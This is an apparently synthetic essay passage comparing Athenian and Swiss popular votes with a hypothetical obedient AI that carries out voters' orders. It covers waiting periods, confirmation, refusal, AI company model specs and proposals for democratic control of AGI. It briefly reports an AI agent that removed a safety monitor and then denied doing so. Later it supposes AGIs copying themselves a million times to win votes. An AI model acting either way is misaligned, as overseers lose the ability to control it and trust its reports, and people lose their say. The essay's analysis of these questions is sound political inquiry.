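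In Athens the Council of 500 also reviewed proposals before the assembly voted, but its members were chosen by lot, so they answered to no party and did not face election. In 406 BC the council introduced the motion against the generals. A body that prepares the agenda is therefore not enough to keep votes calm if it shares the public's mood. The courts after 403 BC were more independent of the assembly, but in the case of Apollodorus a jury may have overturned the better decision.

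### War and high stakes

Nearly all the Athenian decisions that critics remember were about war or followed from it. The citizens were afraid of revolt and invasion, and many had lost relatives. Oligarchic Sparta killed prisoners too, so some of what looks like a fault of popular rule was common to Greek cities at war.

Swiss votes held under threat of invasion, with the usual procedures in force, would best show whether the stakes or the rules explain the calm. But Switzerland suspended citizens' rights during the Second World War, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs. Most members of parliament opposed bringing direct democracy back afterwards, so citizens launched an initiative in 1946 to restore it. It passed on 11 September 1949 with only 50.7% of the vote.

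The Swiss record is calm partly because the country limited popular votes in the years when voters had most to fear. That choice of rules does not help to show how ordinary people would use their power in a crisis. The Athenian assembly governed during the Peloponnesian War except when oligarchs took over, so its record includes crisis decisions that the Swiss record largely lacks.

High stakes don't always make voters reckless. Swiss voters were less willing to end free movement at once than to risk ending it years later through the population cap. Opinion may have changed for other reasons between the two votes, but the results fit the idea that people are more cautious when they can foresee a loss. But losing a trade agreement is a different sort of danger from an enemy fleet, and Swiss voters weren't grieving for relatives, as some Athenians were.

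### What Swiss rules would have changed in Athens

One way to judge how much rules matter is to imagine the Athenians of 427 to 406 BC voting under the Swiss system. The first Mytilene decree would almost certainly have failed, since many citizens regretted it the next morning. Courts would have tried the generals separately, and at least Diomedon, who had wanted the whole fleet to look for survivors, would have had a good chance of acquittal.

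Scione would probably have suffered the same fate, because the Athenians kept to their decision for two years. The Sicilian expedition might well have gone ahead too, although a parliament that checked Segesta's accounts properly might have stopped it.

How much of the difference to credit to rules is guesswork, but a rough estimate is possible. Rules can prevent most decisions that the public would regret within days or months, and they can give an accused person a fair hearing. Delay and the chance to vote again probably contribute most, with help from parliament and the courts, while the secret ballot adds less. There is no good evidence that rules would have stopped the Athenians from wanting to conquer Sicily or to kill the men of a rebel city. Peace and the absence of an empire better explain why the Swiss have not wanted such things.

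The division can't be exact, because circumstances also limit which rules a country can use. A state at peace can spend five years on an initiative about cash, but the Athenian assembly would have lost the city if it had taken that long to respond to an invasion.

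## What changes when an obedient AI carries out the vote

In Athens and Switzerland, people carried out every vote, and they could delay an order, soften it or get it wrong. Suppose a public gave its orders to an AI instead. The AI can do almost anything feasible, understands what the voters meant, and starts as soon as officials announce the result. It has no aims of its own and takes no part in campaigns. If a later vote cancels an earlier one, it follows the later one. It still can't bring back the dead, make a foreign government sign a treaty or carry out two orders that contradict each other.

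No existing AI is this obedient. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Assuming perfect obedience excludes such failures and leaves only the harm that voters themselves could order.

### Stopping an order in time

A public that regrets an order can stop it only if the countermand, the order cancelling it, arrives soon enough. Reconsideration time is how long the same voters take to reach the point where they would reverse their decision. Execution time is how long it takes until nobody can undo the effect. A countermand works only if:

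reconsideration time + delivery time < execution time

| Decision | Reconsideration time | Delivery time | Execution time | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mytilene, 427 BC | About a day | About two days | Slightly over three days | Yes, barely |
| Arginusae generals, 406 BC | Perhaps a year | Minutes | Probably a day or so | No |
| Immigration quotas, 2014 | Up to six years and seven months | None | About three years, as the text stood | Only because parliament left out the quotas |

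If both crews had rowed to Mytilene at the same speed, the length of the trip would have made no difference. To save everyone, the Athenians would have had to change their minds within the few hours that Paches, the commander there, needed to read the decree and get ready, but they took a night. Killing ten thousand men would have taken a while, so a somewhat later ship could still have saved some of them.

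The Swiss figures are rougher because voters never reversed the quotas directly. They came closest in September 2020, when they voted against ending free movement with the EU, though most of them may have preferred the treaty to quotas long before that vote. If the government had imposed quotas at the three-year deadline and the EU had cancelled the treaty in response, the 2020 vote would have come more than three and a half years too late to save the treaty, and the Swiss could not have restored it by voting.

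An obedient AI could carry out a vote almost immediately, before the public had time to change its mind. If an AI had killed the men of Mytilene within minutes of the first vote, the Athenians' regret the next morning would have come too late to save them.

The remaining protection is a waiting period between the vote and carrying it out. If the AI acts and stops instantly, the waiting period only has to be longer than the time voters take to reconsider. Two days would have been enough for Mytilene, but saving the generals might have required a year. A waiting period would have saved Scione only if the Athenians had changed their minds, and they had not done so after two years.

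Athens and Switzerland have both delayed decisions from taking effect, through the Athenian suit against unlawful proposals and the Swiss optional referendum. These delays grow longer only when someone objects, so they hold up little when everyone agrees. A public commanding an AI could similarly require a long wait for orders that kill people or break treaties, and none for orders that are easy to reverse.

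A waiting period is harder to keep in an emergency, since a city under attack can't wait weeks to defend itself. The Swiss parliament can act first, with a popular vote within a year, but this is safe only if the emergency measure can be reversed. Voters might also abolish the waiting period when they were most frightened, as the Athenians suspended their safeguard in 411 BC. Any vote to shorten the waiting period should therefore take effect only after the full period has passed.

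### What a second vote could not repair

A capable AI could also undo more than people can. It could rebuild Mytilene's walls in days and replace the ships that Athens took. Voters would then have longer to reverse a decision to destroy property, but almost no time to reverse a vote for a massacre. The AI still could not revive the generals Athens executed or give Swiss women back the years they spent without a vote.

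Some orders would also prevent the public from reconsidering, as when the Athenians voted the oligarchs known as the Thirty into power. An AI that obeyed whomever the last valid vote had put in charge would have protected the Thirty, and the exiled democrats could not have defeated them. A majority could do something similar on a smaller scale by ordering the AI to strike its opponents off the electoral roll.

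A waiting period helps here only if voters regret the decision before the period ends. A stronger rule would make every transfer of command expire unless the original electorate renewed it. The AI could not let any single vote override that rule, so even a mostly obedient AI would have to refuse at least one kind of order.

### Executors who hesitate

The slow first crew helped to save Mytilene. An AI would never row slowly, unless its designers had built hesitation into it.

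Human reluctance did not reliably stop a vote from being carried out, though. Paches was preparing to obey when the second ship arrived, and Thucydides mentions no soldier who refused to kill at Scione or Melos. Socrates's refusal in 406 BC did not save the generals, because his colleagues gave in to threats. The Swiss parliament managed to rewrite the voters' order on immigration, partly because its members faced no crowd and no court could overrule them. Judging by these few cases, reluctance works best when the people who hesitate are numerous and safe from punishment.

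People can also carry out orders badly or go beyond them. Nicias put off the retreat from Syracuse because he feared the voters, and the Thirty were appointed to draft new laws but used the position to rule Athens. An obedient AI would not have delayed the retreat out of fear, and it would have stopped after drafting the laws.

If an obedient AI replaced the people who carry out votes, the public's greatest loss would probably be the need for those people's consent. An Athenian majority had to find rowers and soldiers, some from the losing side, and a Swiss government has to keep opponents from forcing a referendum on every law. With an obedient AI, 51% of voters could impose almost anything on the other 49% without their help.

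### Obedience, confirmation and refusal

Designers could restore some of this friction by making the AI less strictly obedient. It could ask the public to confirm an order, report that one order conflicts with another, or decline to carry one out.

| What the AI does | Mytilene | Arginusae generals | Immigration quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys at once | Kills the men | Kills the generals | Imposes quotas at the deadline and risks the treaty |
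| Asks again after a day | Probably spares most of them | Probably kills the generals | Probably the same |
| Reports conflicts | Finds no law against the massacre | Points out any rule requiring separate trials | Asks voters to choose between quotas and the treaty |
| Declines some orders | Depends on who set its limits | Depends on who set its limits | Depends on whether the limits cover treaties |

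Reporting conflicts would have helped the Swiss most, because it would have let them make the choice that parliament made for them. Asking again would have helped at Mytilene. Neither would have stopped a majority that had heard the objections and still wanted the same thing.

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company argues that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

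*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews changes to OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave. If it seems that a person might not endorse their request on reflection, the model should check with them. OpenAI's example is someone who may regret sending an angry email. The model can warn the person about consequences they overlooked, but it must not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. It must also support attempts to correct it or shut it down.

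Under these principles, an AI ordered to carry out the Mytilene decree could tell the Athenians that they would probably regret it by morning, and ask whether they wanted to wait. It could not spare the city based on that forecast. But the Spec also contains firm limits, and an order to kill every man in a city would presumably violate them.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an order of command in which OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. A voting public has no place of its own in this order. A government that used the model would be a customer, and the model would not carry out a vote for anything OpenAI had ruled out.

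OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, which predates the revision, argues against training models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be making moral judgements at a very broad level. This is a good argument against an AI that overrules voters whenever it disapproves. It doesn't remove the problem, because whoever writes the firm limits also has to make moral judgements, though fewer of them.

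A smaller change in the revised Spec could matter more to a voting public. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's revision lets users override the principle that the model should control and communicate side effects. If voters had the same power, a majority tired of hearing about treaties and deficits could turn off the warnings.

Microsoft puts more weight on the ability to stop AI. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) connects the company's September 2026 draft with growing industry concern about controlling future systems. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Such an AI would obey a countermand at once, which shortens delivery time but does not lengthen execution time. Human control also would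 not prevent a massacre that the humans in control wanted.

The public could set the AI's limits itself, through a slower and more demanding vote than it uses for ordinary orders. The Athenians did this when they ranked laws above decrees, and the Swiss do it with their constitution. Voters would then be bound only by their own earlier decisions. But neither set of rules did much to protect outsiders. To protect them from a lasting majority, someone else would have to set the limits, and the public would no longer be fully in charge.

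Refusal can also block a good decision. An AI that refused unlawful orders would probably have stopped Apollodorus's army-funding proposal, which may well have been right.

### Orders that seem free

Athenians who voted for a war might have to row in it, and Swiss voters who approve a benefit may have to pay for it. If an AI did the work, much of that burden would disappear or at least become hard to see. The Athenian debate over invading Sicily is a warning, since citizens grew more eager once the expedition seemed safe.

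Swiss voters might not stay thrifty either, since nobody knows what they would want if services cost nothing. Nobody would need to ask them for a tax to fund something like the pension increase.

Some downsides would remain, because land and energy are limited, other countries can retaliate, and a benefit for one group may harm another. An AI that reported only an order's downsides for the voters would leave out the harm to everyone else, such as the people of Mytilene in the Athenian case.

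Abundance could also remove some motives for harm. People who could get an income by asking an AI for it would have less reason to conquer Sicily or seize land on Lesbos. Abundance is less likely to remove revenge and prejudice. Most Swiss voters, for example, had nothing obvious to gain by turning down citizenship applicants because of their origin.

If an AI made orders easy to carry out, voters would probably also issue more of them. Most Swiss citizens already skip some votes. If citizens were asked to vote every day, small groups with strong opinions could win just by turning up.

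### Honest forecasts

A competent AI could at least give voters better information. It could have exposed Segesta's lie and corrected the Swiss government's figure for the marriage penalty. In the trial of the generals, it might have established when the storm began and whether any ship could have reached the survivors.

More accurate facts would not have prevented every bad decision. The Athenians sailed to Sicily despite accurate warnings, and Scione's fate did not depend on any fact they lacked. Some forecasts would also stay uncertain however capable the AI was. For example, it could not have been sure whether the EU would agree to renegotiate free movement, because the EU had not yet decided.

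An AI could give voters a new kind of information, a forecast of their own regret. Before the Mytilene vote, it might have predicted that 60% of those present would want to withdraw the order by morning. A few undecided voters might have reconsidered, and speakers such as Diodotus would have had a better argument for waiting. But the forecast could also have changed the result it predicted. Cleon could have called it proof that the city was losing its nerve and urged the crowd to act before its anger faded.

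Voters would also have to trust the AI's forecasts. After years of being right, an AI could swing almost any vote with a single false prediction, so anyone able to alter its forecasts could mislead voters more effectively than a demagogue like Cleon. Using several independent systems that could publish their reasoning and criticise each other would reduce this risk, though they might all have learned the same mistakes from the same data.

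### Campaigns without the old barriers

AI can affect popular votes long before it can carry them out. The political scientist David Altman thinks it will make them more frequent and less stable. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, Altman (2026) treats initiatives and referendums as safety valves that let people press a grievance through official channels before it turns into unrest. He thinks they work only where strong civic organisations and informed debate support them.

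He argues that three barriers used to limit the number of such votes. Drafting a proposal that would survive in court took lawyers, but a language model can now do it in seconds. Collecting signatures took a large organisation. Now software can find likely supporters and tell volunteers where and when to reach them, while fake profiles create an impression of momentum that attracts real people. Campaigns also used to make much the same case to everyone. They can now tell a pensioner that immigration threatens pensions and a young environmentalist that it damages nature, and opponents may never see either message.

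Altman illustrates the danger with a hypothetical 2029 vote in a European country, in which an AI-driven campaign gets 58% of voters to approve mass deportations and a near-total halt to asylum. A constitutional crisis and violent protests follow. In his story people still have to carry out the law, whereas an obedient AI could finish the deportations before the protests began.

His real examples are weaker. He cites a Hungarian consultation in 2025 and a Qatari referendum in 2024 as votes held too quickly, but rulers, not citizens, called both. In Glarus, a single voter can launch an initiative, yet hardly any pass unchanged against parliament's wishes, so making proposals easier to launch doesn't have to produce many rash laws. But Glarus offers no evidence of what happens when thousands of convincing fake citizens join the debate, and his argument about persuasion is the most worrying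 part of his case.

Altman proposes a compulsory cooling-off period, with moderated public debate, between when an initiative qualifies for the ballot and the vote. He also wants heavy penalties for fake grassroots campaigns and labels on AI-generated political material, though he admits people can remove the labels.

A cooling-off period before the vote would give opponents time to answer a sudden campaign, and Switzerland already allows far more time than most such proposals would. But the Athenians regretted the Mytilene decree only after they had passed it, perhaps because the massacre then felt real to them. If an AI carried out decisions instantly, the public would also need a delay after the vote.

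Altman is less consistent on information. He warns that AI summaries of complex laws make people feel informed when they have missed the trade-offs. Yet he recommends a trusted public platform to summarise the arguments for and against each proposal and its effect on public finances. These positions are compatible only if independent bodies audit the platform, as he proposes for AI used in campaigns, and if voters remember that they have read a summary.

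### Public control of advanced AI

If decisions about AI affect everyone, there is a strong case for letting the public control it despite these dangers. In *AGI and Democracy*, published by Harvard's Ash Center, Lazar and Pascal (2023) argue for public control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or beats the median human at every cognitive task. They object that a few people at a few companies are deciding whether to build it. They think the public should first decide whether it wants AGI at all, and they cite human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back.

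Lazar and Pascal distinguish democratic control from democratic input. A company that invites the public's views still decides which questions to ask and what to do with the answers. Similarly, a Swiss party that is consulted on a bill has less control than one that can force a vote on it. Lazar and Pascal think a democratic route to AGI would probably need a public alternative to the private laboratories, one that works only in the public interest and has far more money than governments had committed.

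They also give a reason to doubt that the public would stay in command of an obedient AI. If the AI governed better than people do, voters would be tempted to let it choose which problems to tackle, and then set their priorities. They add that people who supervise automated systems predictably fail to use the controls they have. Voters asked to confirm every order could end up approving orders without reading them.

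The Swiss have avoided that so far. They leave nearly all lawmaking to parliament but still force referendums on some acts. Citizens can apparently supervise a powerful body for generations if they intervene selectively and have organisations to alert them. But parliament is slow, and its members argue in public. An AI that made thousands of decisions a day would be much harder to follow.

Salmi (2022), in *A democratic way of controlling artificial general intelligence*, presents a thought experiment in which many AGIs live as citizens with their own values and goals, almost the opposite of an obedient servant. They vote, hold office and negotiate with humans and with one another. Society controls the resources they need and can punish an AGI that breaks the law, for example by reducing its electricity. The AGIs' disagreements make it harder for them to unite against humans.

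Such AGIs could refuse to take part in a massacre, so the plan would restore the reluctance that obedience removes, along with the risk that they refuse everything else. Salmi acknowledges that no such system could be flawless, and asks what would happen if one AGI made a million copies of itself and each copy claimed a vote. Humans could become a minority and would then depend on legal protection. The minaret vote shows how weak such protection is when the majority can amend the constitution.

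### How far two small societies can guide

A public that commanded a powerful AI could be far larger and more divided than Athens or Switzerland. Its members might never meet, and they would lack the habits the Swiss built up over more than a century of voting.

A more serious difference is that other people could resist both Athens and Switzerland. Syracuse destroyed the Athenian fleet, and Switzerland limited its policies because it risked losing its treaties with the EU. An AI that always succeeded would prevent such defeats, but voters would also lose the chance to learn from them.

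The comparison could mislead in either direction. The Athenians made their worst decisions in wartime, when many were afraid or grieving, so people whom an AI kept safe might choose more gently. But the Athenians could do only what their ships and money allowed, and nobody knows what else they would have voted for with greater means.

Neither record settles who should belong to the public that gives the orders. The Mytilenians had no vote in Athens, but their envoys could ask for a second meeting. If the voters of one country commanded the AI, everyone else in the world would also have no vote, and an AI that carried out orders instantly would leave them no time to appeal.
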